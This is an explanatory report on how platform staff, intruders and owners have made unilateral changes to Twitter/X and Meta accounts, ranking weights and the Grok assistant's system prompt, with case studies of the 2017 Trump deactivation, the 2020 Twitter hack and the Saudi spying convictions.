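# Unilateral changes by staff and owners to social media accounts, ranking and AI assistants

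## What platform staff can change, and on whose authority

Many of the employees who maintain a social media platform's databases and programs can change what users see or what appears under a user's name. Most such changes follow a routine in which a reviewer applies a written rule or a colleague approves new code before it goes live. A unilateral intervention is a change to accounts, posts, ranking or an AI assistant's behaviour that one person or a few people make outside that routine or by overriding it. Much of the public record on such interventions concerns Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and renamed X in 2023. Since 2025 it has also concerned Grok, a chatbot from Musk's AI company xAI that answers users' questions on X.

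### From the author's account to a reader's feed

Take a single post. It begins in its author's account, and the employees closest to it there are support agents, who help users with lost passwords, stolen accounts and the like. They work with admin tools, internal software for viewing, changing, locking or closing accounts. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection regulator, investigated Twitter after intruders got hold of such tools in 2009. In the FTC's *Twitter, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2010), administrative control includes the ability to reset a password, to view a user's nonpublic tweets and other private information, and to send tweets on the user's behalf. An agent may also be able to deactivate an account, which takes it offline in a way that someone can reverse. (Suspension is different: it is a penalty for breaking the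 platform's rules.)

Staff need these tools for ordinary work such as resetting a lost password, but the same reset can give a stranger control of the account. It therefore matters how many people have access. According to the FTC's complaint (2011), almost all of Twitter's employees had it between July 2006 and July 2009. In *An update on our security incident* (2020), Twitter described access as strictly limited and granted only for valid business reasons.

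Once the author publishes a post, the platform's servers store it. X keeps recent posts in a fast in-memory store called Thunder, which supplies them to the feeds of the author's followers, according to the description X (2026) published with its code. Engineers maintain this storage layer and need production access, which is permission to change the live system rather than a test copy. Production access lets an engineer reach the underlying data and programs, so it allows more than an admin tool, which offers only the actions its designers built in.

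Many people at Twitter had this access, according to its former head of security, Peiter Zatko. The company dismissed him in January 2022, and he took his complaints to the authorities that summer and then to the Senate. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators, Zatko (2022) stated that every engineer received production access on joining. KTVZ's *Twitter is unable to catch and remove foreign agents in its ranks* reports from his testimony that engineers made up about half of some 7,000 employees. Zatko explained that Twitter had never built a proper test environment, so engineers tested their work on the live service and needed access to do it. He and a vice-president of engineering pushed for a test environment but made almost no progress.

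When a reader opens the "For You" feed, the platform first collects candidate posts, because it cannot rank every post for every reader. In 2023 Twitter described a pool of about 1,500 candidates, and said that an average feed drew half its posts from accounts the reader followed and half from accounts they didn't. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), a study of the code that X released in 2025, gives a figure of about 1,700 candidates.

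A ranking score is the number that the feed computes for each candidate post to decide the order in which posts appear. On X, a model predicts how likely this reader is to like, repost, reply to or report the post, and the program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Actions such as blocking or reporting carry negative weights, so a post likely to annoy the reader ranks lower. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the formula's probabilities from its weights. The probabilities are forecasts, which can be right or wrong. The weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth, and the platform can easily change them. In the weights Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In August 2026 X published a new list,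 in which a reply counts 5.

Changing one weight can reverse the ranking of two posts. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the model gives a question about tax policy a 2% chance of a reply, 3% of a repost and 20% of a like, and gives a cat picture 0.5%, 5% and 40%. If a reply has a weight of 13.5, the tax question scores 0.40 and the cat picture 0.32. If staff cut that weight to 5 and leave the other two unchanged, the tax question scores 0.23 and the cat picture 0.28. Staff can do this without touching either post or account, and neither author would have any way of knowing.

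Many of these numbers are stored outside the program, in configuration that engineers can set separately. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of a factor that lowers the score of posts from accounts the reader does not follow. The released code sets it to 0.75, but the live system may override that value, and the release does not include the live setting.

After scoring posts, X's system applies a final visibility filter that removes deleted posts, spam, violence and gore. Human reviewers also decide whether reported posts break the rules, and their decisions can remove a post from every feed at once. Some platforms have curators who can manually boost a chosen post, giving it more views than it would have received from its ranking score alone.

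X has given part of this work to Grok, a language model. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code uses Grok to moderate, annotate and rank posts, though the release left out the prompts containing its instructions. Users also talk to Grok directly as an assistant. In that role it has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator that it receives before the user's message. Anyone who can edit the system prompt can change the answers that every user gets from then on, without retraining the model.

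Executives may have none of these permissions and rarely need them. They can give an order to someone who does.

### Rogue staff, outsiders and owners

A person can have the technical ability to make a change without having the authority to decide on it. The same change, made with the same credentials, can therefore be ordinary work or sabotage depending on whether the person who made it had that authority. News reports tend to group all such events as insider access, which is a poor guide to prevention because a measure that stops a disgruntled employee may not stop a thief or a chief executive.

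A rogue intervention is a change by someone who had the technical access but not the authority, such as the Twitter support worker who deactivated Donald Trump's account on their last day at work in November 2017. Better passwords don't prevent this, because the person is using their own login. Platforms can reduce the risk by giving fewer people the tools, giving each person fewer powers, and requiring two-person approval, where a change takes effect only after a second person agrees to it. Logs also help, mostly by making people expect to be caught. But when senators asked Zatko whether Twitter could tell if an employee had improperly looked at user data, he said that in general it could not.

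An outsider using staff access is a different problem because no employee decided to make the change, although the log may look the same. In July 2020 attackers phoned Twitter employees, obtained their credentials and tweeted from 45 accounts. Most remedies for this involve login security. After the 2009 break-ins, the FTC had already faulted Twitter for allowing administrative passwords that were common dictionary words, letting staff keep them in plain text in personal email, and failing to lock an account after repeated wrong guesses. Fixing those failures would not stop a rogue employee. Restricting each person's access to what the job requires, which was also on the FTC's list, helps against both threats, since a thief who steals an agent's credentials gets only that agent's powers.

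Neither set of measures does much about owner-directed changes, which are ordered by the person who controls the company. One example is the boost that Twitter's engineers reportedly gave Musk's own posts in February 2023. Two-person approval offers little protection when the owner can replace an approver who refuses. Logs would record the change, but the owner who ordered it would be the one reading them. The FTC's settlement did not cover such changes either. As the FTC summarised it, the order required Twitter to guard against unauthorised administrative control and to stop misrepresenting how well it protected users' nonpublic information. An owner's instruction to rank certain posts higher is authorised by definition and need not involve anyone's private data. The remaining sources of pressure are disclosure rules, outside measurement and staff who refuse to make the change.

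An owner can also have the authority to make a change and still be dishonest about it. Owners are entitled to redesign a feed, but if the company has told users that the feed treats everybody alike, a quiet exception for one account makes that statement false, no matter who approved it.

It is often unclear whether an employee made a change without permission or on orders. The answer depends on a conversation that perhaps three people witnessed. The source of the account matters, because a company would much rather announce that an employee acted alone than that the boss asked for the change.

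### How far to trust the evidence

A criminal conviction is the strongest evidence available, because the defendant has had the chance to challenge the case with a lawyer's help. In August 2022 a US court convicted a former Twitter manager of charges connected with spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had used his insider knowledge to get into accounts and find personal information about dissidents, KTVZ reported. Such verdicts are rare, though, and each covers only the conduct that prosecutors charged. Here that conduct was looking at data, so the verdict is little help in judging how often staff changed anything.

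A complaint filed in court looks just as official but is much weaker evidence, because it contains one side's allegations. Repetition can make those allegations seem better supported than they are. The Department of Justice's 2022 complaint against Twitter, for example, includes passages on employees' access to private information that restate what the FTC had alleged more than a decade before. On this point, the FTC's 2010 notice, its 2011 complaint and the 2022 lawsuit all rest on a single investigation, so they don't independently confirm one another.

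The FTC's claims never went to trial because Twitter settled. They still deserve more weight than a press report, because a regulator can demand internal documents and the claim about 2006 to 2009 is specific enough that Twitter could have disproved it if it were wrong. Later assurances that Twitter had improved are less reliable. The order required an independent professional to assess the company every two years for ten years, but Zatko told senators that Twitter tended to answer the FTC's questions about a weakness with one very specific example of a fix, presented as though it were typical. He wanted the FTC to demand data it could check and to use auditors the company was not paying.

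A company's admission against its own interest, such as Twitter's count of the accounts compromised in 2020, is usually safe to believe, at least as a minimum. Reassurances can mislead even when they are true. In the same post, Twitter wrote that access to its support tools was strictly limited. Zatko's claim that every engineer received production access does not contradict this, because production access is a different route to accounts. But a reader of the 2020 post would have concluded that few employees could tamper with an account, and if Zatko is right, thousands could.

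Twitter's former head of security made these claims in answers to a Senate committee after losing his job at the company. Twitter said his claims were inaccurate, according to Caplin News, a news site at Florida International University. He knew about the missing logs firsthand, because he repeatedly asked who had touched some system and was told that nobody could find out. His more alarming claim, that anyone with basic production access could work out how to tweet as any user, is hearsay from numerous engineers, though they were well placed to know.

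Even the risk that worried him most was only a possibility. CNN (2022) reported that after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, he feared that an employee sympathetic to the attackers might manipulate the platform, and tried to restrict production access for that reason. Leaked material, too, often shows only what staff could do. Fortune (2023) described screenshots, which another former employee had given to the Washington Post, of internal code that let an engineer tweet from any account. If genuine, the screenshots prove that the function existed, but not that anyone misused it. That former employee also said that using the function left no record of who was responsible, so the lack of a known culprit does not show that it was never misused.

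Researchers outside the company can measure what the platform does without relying on anyone's word, for instance by running test accounts and recording what appears in their feeds. But Bekavac and Mayer point out that such tests can show how a system behaves, not why. A sudden jump in one account's views might come from an order, a bug or a change in weights that happened to favour it.

X has published a lot of its code, but this does not close that gap. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported that X released code again in January 2026 and that Musk promised a new release every four weeks. In the 2025 release of roughly 615,000 lines, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where live code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The release also contained code from 2023 that the current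 system no longer ran, which could easily mislead a casual reader. Nobody outside X can confirm that it runs the code it publishes.

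## The 2017 deactivation of Donald Trump's Twitter account

On 2 November 2017, the Twitter account of President Donald Trump, which had 41.7 million followers, disappeared for about eleven minutes. A contractor on his last day of work had deactivated it. It is less clear whether he meant to, partly because he has explained it in more than one way.

### From a user's report to a missing page

The contractor was Bahtiyar Duysak, a 28-year-old German who worked at Twitter's San Francisco office. The technology news site TechCrunch named him on 29 November and published an interview. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Mother Jones (Rios, 2017), Duysak said his goodbyes and worked until the last hour before Twitter was due to shut off his computer access. Near the end of the shift, an alert arrived because a user had reported Trump's account. Duysak later told Reuters that the alert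 came an hour before he was due to leave (Busvine, 2017).

The alert was routine. DW's *German behind short-lived closure of @realDonaldTrump* (2017) noted that users had reported Trump's account repeatedly. Duysak's department reviewed such reports and decided how to respond. He did something that started the deactivation, closed his computer and left the building. In a CNN interview carried by WTKR's *The guy who took down Trump’s Twitter account* (2017), he declined to say exactly what he had done.

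The account went down hours after Duysak acted, according to TechCrunch, and neither the site nor Duysak explained the delay, according to Fortune's *An Ex-Twitter Worker Claims He Shut Down Donald Trump’s Account*. GBH (2017) reported that the page vanished shortly before 7 p.m. Eastern time, about 4 p.m. in San Francisco, and was working again by 7:03. If the delay did last hours, Duysak must have acted by early afternoon and finished work early that day.

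While the account was down, visitors saw "Sorry, that page doesn't exist!" Koerner and Warzel pointed out in *A Twitter Employee Shut Down Trump's Account On Their Last Day* that a suspended account would have shown a different error page. A careful observer could therefore tell that Twitter had not suspended the president for breaking its rules. Whoever took the account down did not send or alter any tweets, according to a Reuters report published by Garowe Online as *Twitter employee briefly shuts Trump account, putting controls in question*. Trump was tweeting again within about half an hour. He posted five times that night without mentioning the outage, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) reported, and blamed "a rogue employee" the next morning.

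### A temporary worker with a one-click tool

Twitter called the person responsible a customer support employee. Duysak did roughly that job, but he worked for Pro Unlimited, a company that supplies temporary staff to Silicon Valley firms. It had placed him in the operations team of Trust and Safety, the Twitter division that deals with abuse and rule-breaking. Correspondence that Reuters saw showed that he started on 24 July as a "safety policy operations agent", checking suspected violations that Twitter's automatic systems could not deal with. BuzzFeed News' *This Is The Man Who Deactivated The President’s Twitter Account* gives his time there as about four months, which is slightly too long.

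Duysak cut short his six-month assignment. He told CNN that he didn't want to extend his work visa and had spoken to Pro Unlimited and Twitter about making 2 November his last day.

The temporary worker who deactivated the president's account had three months' experience. A former senior employee told BuzzFeed News that hundreds of people had enough access to deactivate an account, and that more could suspend one. The tool was a dashboard that required no engineering skill, and anyone with the right permission could deactivate an account in one click.

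The New York Times also reported that hundreds of employees and contractors had such tools, according to Newshub's *Contractor blamed for taking down Trump's Twitter account* (2017). *Trump's account was deactivated after years of employees warning Twitter* (Newton, 2017) gave a similar figure. Their agreement adds only limited support, because reporters relied heavily on unnamed insiders and may have spoken to some of the same ones. Reuters could not determine a number, and Twitter declined to give one.

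The same former senior employee said Twitter had discussed a "two keys" rule for verified or high-profile accounts but never put it in place, which is the best evidence on why nobody had to approve the deactivation. One anonymous source is thin support, but former employees also told Newton that the lack of protection for very prominent accounts was a known problem inside the company. One of them objected that someone in Singapore, where Twitter had contractors, shouldn't be making a three-second decision about a verified account.

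However, the unexplained delay is hard to reconcile with the one-click tool. The request may have waited in a queue, an automatic process may have carried it out later, or a colleague may have completed it for Duysak. Nothing in the reporting makes any of these more likely than the others. If a colleague did complete it, then a second person at Twitter was involved after all and let the deactivation through.

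Several former employees gave Newton a decent reason for making the tool fast. If a hacker got into the president's account, support staff would need to shut it down immediately. Joseph Lorenzo Hall, chief technologist at the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, thought Twitter should require two people to deactivate certain high-profile accounts, which would keep the process quick for nearly everybody else. But a slow shutdown would do the most damage if a president's account were hijacked, so a second approver would have to be available at all hours.

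The tool had limits as well. Customer service staff could suspend or remove accounts and delete individual tweets, WSVN reported. They could not read private messages or tweet as the account's owner, according to people who spoke to BuzzFeed News and to Newton. Duysak could silence Trump, then, but probably could not have impersonated him. (What Twitter's engineers could do is a separate matter.)

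Twitter may already have limited the number of employees who could access Trump's account. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2017 that the company did so after his inauguration that January, according to a Verge article republished by MyJoyOnline. If so, either the limit still allowed a temporary contractor access or it did not cover the route he used.

### Accident or gesture

Reuters' *A Twitter Employee ‘Inadvertently Deactivated’ Trump’s Account on Last Day at Work* (2017) includes two statements Twitter issued that evening. In the first, Twitter said that an employee had "inadvertently deactivated" the account through human error. A few hours later, it said that a customer support employee had deactivated the account on their last day, and that the company was conducting a full internal review.

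Twitter's second statement did not mention error or accident, as GBH noticed, and some journalists took the omission as an admission. Daily Maverick's *Outgoing Twitter worker responsible for Trump account outage* reported that Twitter had indicated the worker acted intentionally, which goes further than Twitter did. The second statement added the suspicious detail that it was the worker's last day, but it gave no motive, and people can also make mistakes on their last day. Twitter had used the word "inadvertently" in its first statement, before it finished investigating, and neither withdrew nor repeated it. The company later declined to share details of its investigation, and in December it still would not confirm that Duysak was the worker.

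Duysak called the deactivation a mistake from the start. NPR's *Man who deactivated Trump’s Twitter account* (2017) reported that he told TechCrunch, "I didn't break any rules." He also said he never thought the account would go offline. The Next Web's *Ex-Twitter employee explains how he deactivated Trump’s account* (2017) linked this expectation to Twitter's policy of treating Trump's account as newsworthy, which protected it from removal even for tweets that might have got another user banned. In this version, Duysak knew the account was Trump's when he clicked to deactivate it.

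In December he told Reuters that he hadn't been paying attention and thought he was dealing with one of the many fake Trump accounts. This doesn't fit well with his earlier explanation, because a reviewer who believes he is closing a fake account has good reason to expect it to close.

The later version has some support. Duysak told CNN that he realised what had happened only when he saw reports of Twitter's statement about an employee's last day. If he had knowingly clicked on the president's account, the news that it had vanished should have been enough for him to realise, unless he heard that news and the statement at the same time. But he also told TechCrunch, in a video, that there were "millions of people who would take actions against [Trump] if they had the possibility" and that his own case was "just random", which is a strange way to talk about an account he thought was fake.

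TechCrunch called the act a "throwaway gesture", and other outlets repeated the phrase. The phrase is often the main evidence for intent, but it is TechCrunch's description, not a quotation from Duysak. According to *The Guy Who Shut Down Trump's Twitter Account* (Kan, 2017), Duysak said in the same interview that he hadn't done anything on purpose.

Duysak called it a coincidence that the deactivation happened on his last day. There were about 73 working days from 24 July to 2 November, so if he was equally likely to make the mistake on any of them, the chance that he made it on the last one was about 1.4%. But deliberate last-day abuse had happened at Twitter before. A former employee told Newton that people had "dropped the mic" on their way out by deleting accounts, and that the company had caught each case quickly and kept it from becoming public.

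This makes a deliberate act more likely, but the 1.4% is too low. People saying their goodbyes are presumably more careless than usual, and Duysak said he was tired and had a headache that day. Twitter had also briefly suspended its own chief executive, Jack Dorsey, a year earlier, which Dorsey said was a mistake.

His politics don't settle the question. He told CNN that he admired Trump's success, and a friend told BuzzFeed News that he didn't seem passionate about politics. But he told Reuters that some of Trump's later posts broke Twitter's ban on hate speech, although his job had been to judge posts against that ban.

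The most likely explanation is that Duysak clicked to deactivate the account on purpose, without much thought, and expected a safeguard to stop the deactivation, but the public evidence can't establish this. Twitter's records might show whether he had opened the president's profile or clicked past a warning, which would help test the claim about a fake account.

If Duysak honestly mistook the account for a fake, he was doing his job badly, and was careless rather than the "rogue employee" Trump described. If he knew whose account it was, his defence that he did nothing he "wasn't authorized to do" is true only in the sense that Twitter's software let him deactivate it. Twitter had not given him the authority to take the president offline.

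BuzzFeed News raised the possibility that Duysak could be prosecuted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law, if he had gone well beyond his authorised access. Duysak said that his lawyer had been in touch with the FBI and had assured him he had no case to answer.

### Why it lasted eleven minutes

Twitter could fix the problem quickly because people were bound to notice that an account with more than 41 million followers had vanished, and the company only had to switch it back on. The same support staff could also delete a single tweet, and that deletion would have been much easier to miss.

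Twitter seems to have been good at reversing this kind of abuse but poor at preventing it. Its internal checks seem to have helped very little. If TechCrunch was right about the delay, Twitter had hours to catch the deactivation before it took effect, but nobody did. According to the former employee, earlier abuses by staff on their last day came to light quickly, but only after the fact.

Prevention is harder with a departing worker, because the threat of dismissal no longer deters them. One former employee told Newton that companies should make the repercussions "really harsh", but on a worker's last day only legal action and damage to their reputation remain. Twitter could have withdrawn Duysak's power to deactivate accounts some days before he left and given him other work, but he kept it until the end of his final shift.

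A quick reversal would not always be enough. Another former employee asked Newton to imagine a government recruiting someone inside Twitter to shut down accounts "at a really key time". Trump's account was down for eleven minutes on an ordinary Thursday evening, with no visible harm, but losing it suddenly during a military crisis might have done harm because he used it to announce policy.

### The extra protection on Trump's account

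On 3 November Twitter said that it had "implemented safeguards" and would not share all the details. It declined to say what special protection high-profile users had. At the end of the month it added only that it had taken "a number of steps", citing the need to protect its security measures. This was reasonable, since a description of the safeguards could help someone get round them, but the secrecy also meant that nobody outside Twitter could check whether deactivating such an account now required a second person's approval.

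In 2020, Vice reported that Twitter had put stronger protections specifically on Trump's account after the contractor's action. The account was not affected by the July 2020 attack. The New York Times attributed this to extra protection added after "past incidents", citing an unnamed senior White House official and an unnamed Twitter employee. Fortune (2020) reported that Twitter said at the time that certain VIP accounts had extra protections.

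The protection therefore probably existed. It is unclear whether it stopped the attackers, because nobody has shown that they tried to get into Trump's account. It is also unclear how much of the protection Twitter added because of Duysak, since the company had reportedly restricted access months before he deactivated the account.

Restrictions on staff would not have stopped someone who had the password. In October 2020 a security researcher named Gevers claimed to have logged in to Trump's account with "maga2020!". Fortune could not verify the screenshots that supposedly proved it.

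Twitter did not do enough to protect other politicians' accounts, whatever it did for Trump's. In July 2020, the attackers took over the accounts of Joe Biden, who was running for president, and former president Barack Obama.

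## Support tools used to take over accounts and look up users

Bahtiyar Duysak deactivated Trump's account in 2017 without giving anyone else control of it. Support tools can also be used to transfer an account to someone else or look up its owner's private details, and people outside the company will pay for both.

### From password recovery to takeover

A user who forgets a password can normally reset it with a link or code sent to the email address on file. The platform assumes that whoever can read that inbox owns the account. A user who has also lost access to the inbox can't reset the password this way, so support agents need a way to put a new address on the account. The platform then treats whoever can read the new inbox as the owner.

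An attacker with access to the tool can replace an account's email address, request a password reset and use the message sent to the new address to choose a new password. The owner then can't log in, and any further reset emails go to the attacker. Former Twitter employees thought this was the likely method in the July 2020 attack, according to a news report quoted in Hot Air's *How the massive Twitter hack may have happened* (2020). They also said the tool displayed a user's registered phone number, their location and the IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) used to log in.

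A security researcher who goes by Lucky225 and controlled the account @6 described its takeover to Krebs on Security (2020), a news site about computer crime. He used two-factor authentication, which requires a one-time code as well as a password, and an app on his phone generated the codes. The attackers switched that protection off. Just before 2 p.m. Eastern time on 15 July, a password reset code went to both his phone number and the email address the attackers had added. Lucky225 said that Twitter's tool apparently let staff change a user's email address without notifying the user. He was still locked out the next day.

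A notice to his old address could have warned him, but only if he had read it before the attackers finished the reset. A mandatory wait between changing the address and resetting the password would protect owners better, but it would also keep genuine users out for longer, including people whose accounts a thief was already using.

### The July 2020 Twitter hack

The attackers phoned Twitter employees, pretended to be from the company's IT department and persuaded some to reveal their login details. According to Twitter, some of the employees they first targeted could not use the account tools, but the attackers used the stolen logins to study the company's internal systems and then targeted employees who could.

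The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks, insurers and cryptocurrency firms, conducted the most detailed public inquiry. It investigated because the attackers had hijacked the accounts of several cryptocurrency firms it supervised, and it published its *Twitter Investigation Report* on 14 October 2020. According to SecurityWeek's *Twitter Hack*, DFS found that the attackers took over the accounts roughly 24 hours after their first phone calls, and it found no evidence that any employee had knowingly helped them.

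The attackers started with very short usernames such as @6 and @B, which hackers collect and resell. Krebs on Security reported that a user called Chaewon, on a forum devoted to hijacked accounts, offered to change the email address on any Twitter account for $250, or to provide access for $2,000 to $3,000. A British buyer, Joseph O'Connor, agreed to pay $10,000 for access to one account, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *U.K. Citizen Sentenced To Five Years In Prison For Cybercrime Offenses*.

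The dates of this trade don't quite fit the 24-hour timeline. Krebs on Security placed Chaewon's offer in the days before the attack, and the prosecutors dated the attackers' access to early July, but DFS put the first calls on 14 July. The attackers may have had access for longer than DFS thought, or Chaewon may have been advertising something he did not yet have and the prosecutors may have been imprecise about the date.

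On the afternoon of 15 July, the hijackers used some of the stolen accounts to post screenshots of Twitter's internal tool. About an hour after @6 was taken over, the account of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, announced a bitcoin giveaway. Similar posts followed on the accounts of other exchanges, and then on those of Joe Biden, Barack Obama, Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk, among others. The posts promised to double any bitcoin that readers sent. The hijackers did not need the internal code that reportedly let engineers tweet from any account, because they could log in with a new password.

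By Twitter's final count, the attackers targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45, opened the direct messages of 36 and downloaded the data of seven. The National Law Review mistakenly reported that about 130 accounts had posted the scam, but that was the number targeted. Twitter had first said that the attackers downloaded data from up to eight accounts, none of which had the verification badge it gave to well-known users. One of the 36 inboxes belonged to an elected official in the Netherlands. As of 22 July, Twitter had no sign that the attackers had opened any other politician's messages.

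This pattern suggests that the attackers mostly wanted usernames and bitcoin. They also had the means to damage an election or blackmail a politician, at least for a few hours.

The attackers made surprisingly little money from the scam. Krebs on Security checked the public transaction record the next day and found that the bitcoin address had received almost 13 bitcoin, worth about $117,000, while DFS put the total at about $118,000. The Chain Bulletin's *New York DFS Reveals Twitter Cybersecurity Issues* reports that DFS credited Coinbase with stopping about 5,670 transfers worth around $1.3 million and Square with stopping 358 worth roughly $51,000. The blocked transfers were worth about eleven times what the attackers took, so cryptocurrency companies with no control over Twitter's tools prevented most of the potential loss.

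#### Over a thousand people with the tools

DFS found that more than 1,000 Twitter employees could use the internal tools, for work such as maintaining accounts, reviewing content and answering reports of rule-breaking. Two former employees had already given Reuters a similar figure, which included contractors at firms such as Cognizant, an outsourcing company (Menn, Paul and Satter, 2020, *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid Hack*). Another former employee had put the number only in the hundreds. The DFS figure deserves the most weight because it comes from an official investigation rather than from former employees' memories.

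Twitter overstated the restrictions on its support tools when it called access "strictly limited", although DFS accepted that there were some limits. The company seems to have given the tools to everyone whose job might require them, which at a platform of that size meant more than a thousand people.

After the attack, Twitter further cut the number of people with access and warned users that it would be slower to answer support requests and reports about tweets. So at least some of the access had been useful, and Twitter could have reduced the risk earlier but had chosen faster responses instead.

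Reducing the number of people with access gives attackers fewer targets, but they still need to fool only one. Edward Amoroso, a former security chief at AT&T, told Menn and colleagues that Twitter should have split responsibilities and required more than one person to approve the most sensitive changes. John Adams, who had worked on security at Twitter, suggested a two-person rule for key settings on any account with more than 10,000 followers. That rule would have covered Biden's and Musk's accounts, but it might not have covered the usernames the attackers stole first, because an account like @6 is valuable for its name and may have few followers.

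#### What followed for the attackers and for Twitter

The day after the attack, Krebs on Security published evidence pointing to O'Connor but left open how important he was. Prosecutors later described him as a buyer who talked about purchasing accounts with the co-conspirators who had obtained the tools. He pleaded guilty in May 2023 and received five years in prison the following month. That sentence is a poor guide to how a court would punish the Twitter attack alone, because it also covers the theft of cryptocurrency worth about $794,000, takeovers of TikTok and Snapchat accounts, and the stalking of two people.

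DFS harshly criticized Twitter, which had no chief information security officer at the time and lacked adequate access controls and monitoring, according to Cooley (2020), in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report*. The regulator wanted a new oversight council to designate some platforms as "systemically important", as the United States has done with large financial institutions since the 2008 crisis. An expert agency would supervise those platforms and test how well they could withstand attacks or election interference.

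DFS had an interest in this conclusion because its report offered the cybersecurity rules it had written for financial firms in 2017 as a model for social media companies. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thought the proposal would need new legislation and expected DFS to seek a role in any new system (*New York DFS Calls for Regulation of Social Media Platforms*, 2020). This does not undermine the factual findings, though. Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told investors that the company had fallen behind on restricting its internal tools.

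### Meta's "Oops" channel

DFS cleared Twitter's staff of knowingly helping the hackers in July 2020, but some hackers claimed to have help from staff. Nick Bax, an analyst at a group that campaigns against phone-number hijacking, told Menn and colleagues that he had seen forum users mention "Twitter plugs", meaning cooperative employees, since 2017. Such claims are weak evidence, because anyone selling stolen accounts benefits from seeming to have inside help. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, accused its own workers.

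The channel they allegedly abused was called Oops, short for Online Operations. It dates from Facebook's early years and let employees help people they knew who had forgotten a password or lost an email address, according to Dawn's *Meta confirms axing dozens for taking over Facebook accounts*. SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly fires employees for account takeovers and accepting bribes* (2022) reports that friends, family, business partners and public figures were eligible. Oops handled about 50,000 tasks in 2020, according to The Verge's *Meta reportedly punished dozens of employees for offering an inside line to account recovery*.

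On 17 November 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors over the previous year for improperly taking over accounts. Some were contractors who worked as security guards at Meta's buildings and had access to the Oops support tool, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *WSJ report* (2022). Meta alleged that in some cases workers had taken thousands of dollars in bribes from outside hackers, according to Circuit Magazine's *Meta fires security guards for hijacking user accounts*. *Meta Fires Employees and Contractors for Improperly Accessing Users' Accounts* (Dissent, 2022) quotes a Rolling Stone article about workers who charged people to get back into their own accounts, or took over accounts and sold them back to their owners.

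The many outlets that covered the story were all repeating the Journal, which relied on internal documents and unnamed people. Some also made its claims stronger. SiliconANGLE wrote that Meta had fired more than two dozen workers, but the Journal had written "fired or disciplined", so the number fired could be much lower. These are Meta's accusations against its own workers, and the coverage did not describe any court testing them.

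A single bribed worker could file many tasks, and Meta could only punish the workers it caught, so comparing two dozen workers with 50,000 tasks doesn't show that abuse was rare.

Part of the demand came from Meta's poor service. Users who were locked out and couldn't reach the company turned to outside firms with contacts among the staff, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Workers 'Hijacked' Instagram Accounts and Demanded Bribes* (2022). Some of these customers presumably owned the accounts they were paying to recover. Although a bribe that returns an account to its owner seems fairly harmless by itself, a worker who takes money from strangers can't easily tell an owner from a thief, and has a reason not to check too closely.

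Oops depended on employees vouching for people. An employee's word that a locked-out user is her brother is probably better evidence than most online forms can provide, but it is worthless if she is willing to take money to vouch for people. Descriptions of employees highlighting special cases, and of a queue of tasks, suggest that one worker made a request and another carried it out. If so, two people may have taken part in many of these takeovers. The second was no safeguard because they relied on what the first had told them, and two-person approval works only if the second person checks something independently.

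### Twitter employees accused of spying for Saudi Arabia

US prosecutors accused two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, of looking up critics of the Saudi government. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 but did not rule on the accusation against Alzabarah.

Abouammo worked at Twitter from 2013 to 2015 and managed its media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa, according to The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. He had no obvious need for dissidents' private details in that job. Yet he gave a high-level Saudi official confidential information about two dissidents who posted on Twitter, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. United States* (2026).

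According to Legal Newsline's *Cato asks justices to limit forum shopping in criminal case*, the FBI was investigating alleged Saudi efforts to identify citizens who had criticised the government on Twitter. A phone number or an IP address may be enough for a government to find someone who posts under a false name.

Sources differ on what he received. The Supreme Court said he received $300,000 in wire transfers. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, cited prosecutors who described two transfers of $100,000 each and a watch worth $42,000. The Court's figure is safer to use for the transfers, though its ruling did not depend on the amount.

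#### The invoice

In October 2018, two FBI agents from San Francisco interviewed Abouammo at his home in Seattle, where he had started a consulting business. He denied passing on confidential information and told them that the official had paid him for consulting. When they asked for documents, he went upstairs, made a fake invoice while they waited and emailed it to one of them. Back in San Francisco, the agents saw from the file's timestamps that he had created it during their visit.

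Prosecutors charged him in San Francisco with acting as a foreign agent, wire and honest services fraud, conspiracy to commit that fraud, money laundering and falsifying a record. Honest services fraud roughly means taking bribes or kickbacks in breach of a duty to an employer or the public. The jury convicted him on six counts, one of them for the invoice. A judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison, and he left in June 2025 while his appeal continued.

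On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the invoice conviction because the trial on that count had taken place in the wrong district. The US Constitution entitles defendants to a trial where the crime happened. The government argued that San Francisco was acceptable because Abouammo had meant to obstruct an investigation based there. Justice Elena Kagan answered that the law on falsifying records forbids only the act of falsifying. A person who forges a document to mislead investigators has committed the whole crime even if he then leaves it in a drawer. Abouammo falsified the invoice in Seattle, so prosecutors should have tried him there.

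The other five convictions stand, including those for his conduct at Twitter, which were for acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government and for wire and honest services fraud. The Court did not find that the invoice was genuine, nor did it question the evidence that he had passed on users' information.

### Changing an account and reading its data

The 2020 attackers changed accounts and read private messages. The workers Meta accused had changed who controlled an account. Abouammo's convictions concern only information he passed on, and the official who paid him had good reason to want the dissidents' accounts left unchanged.

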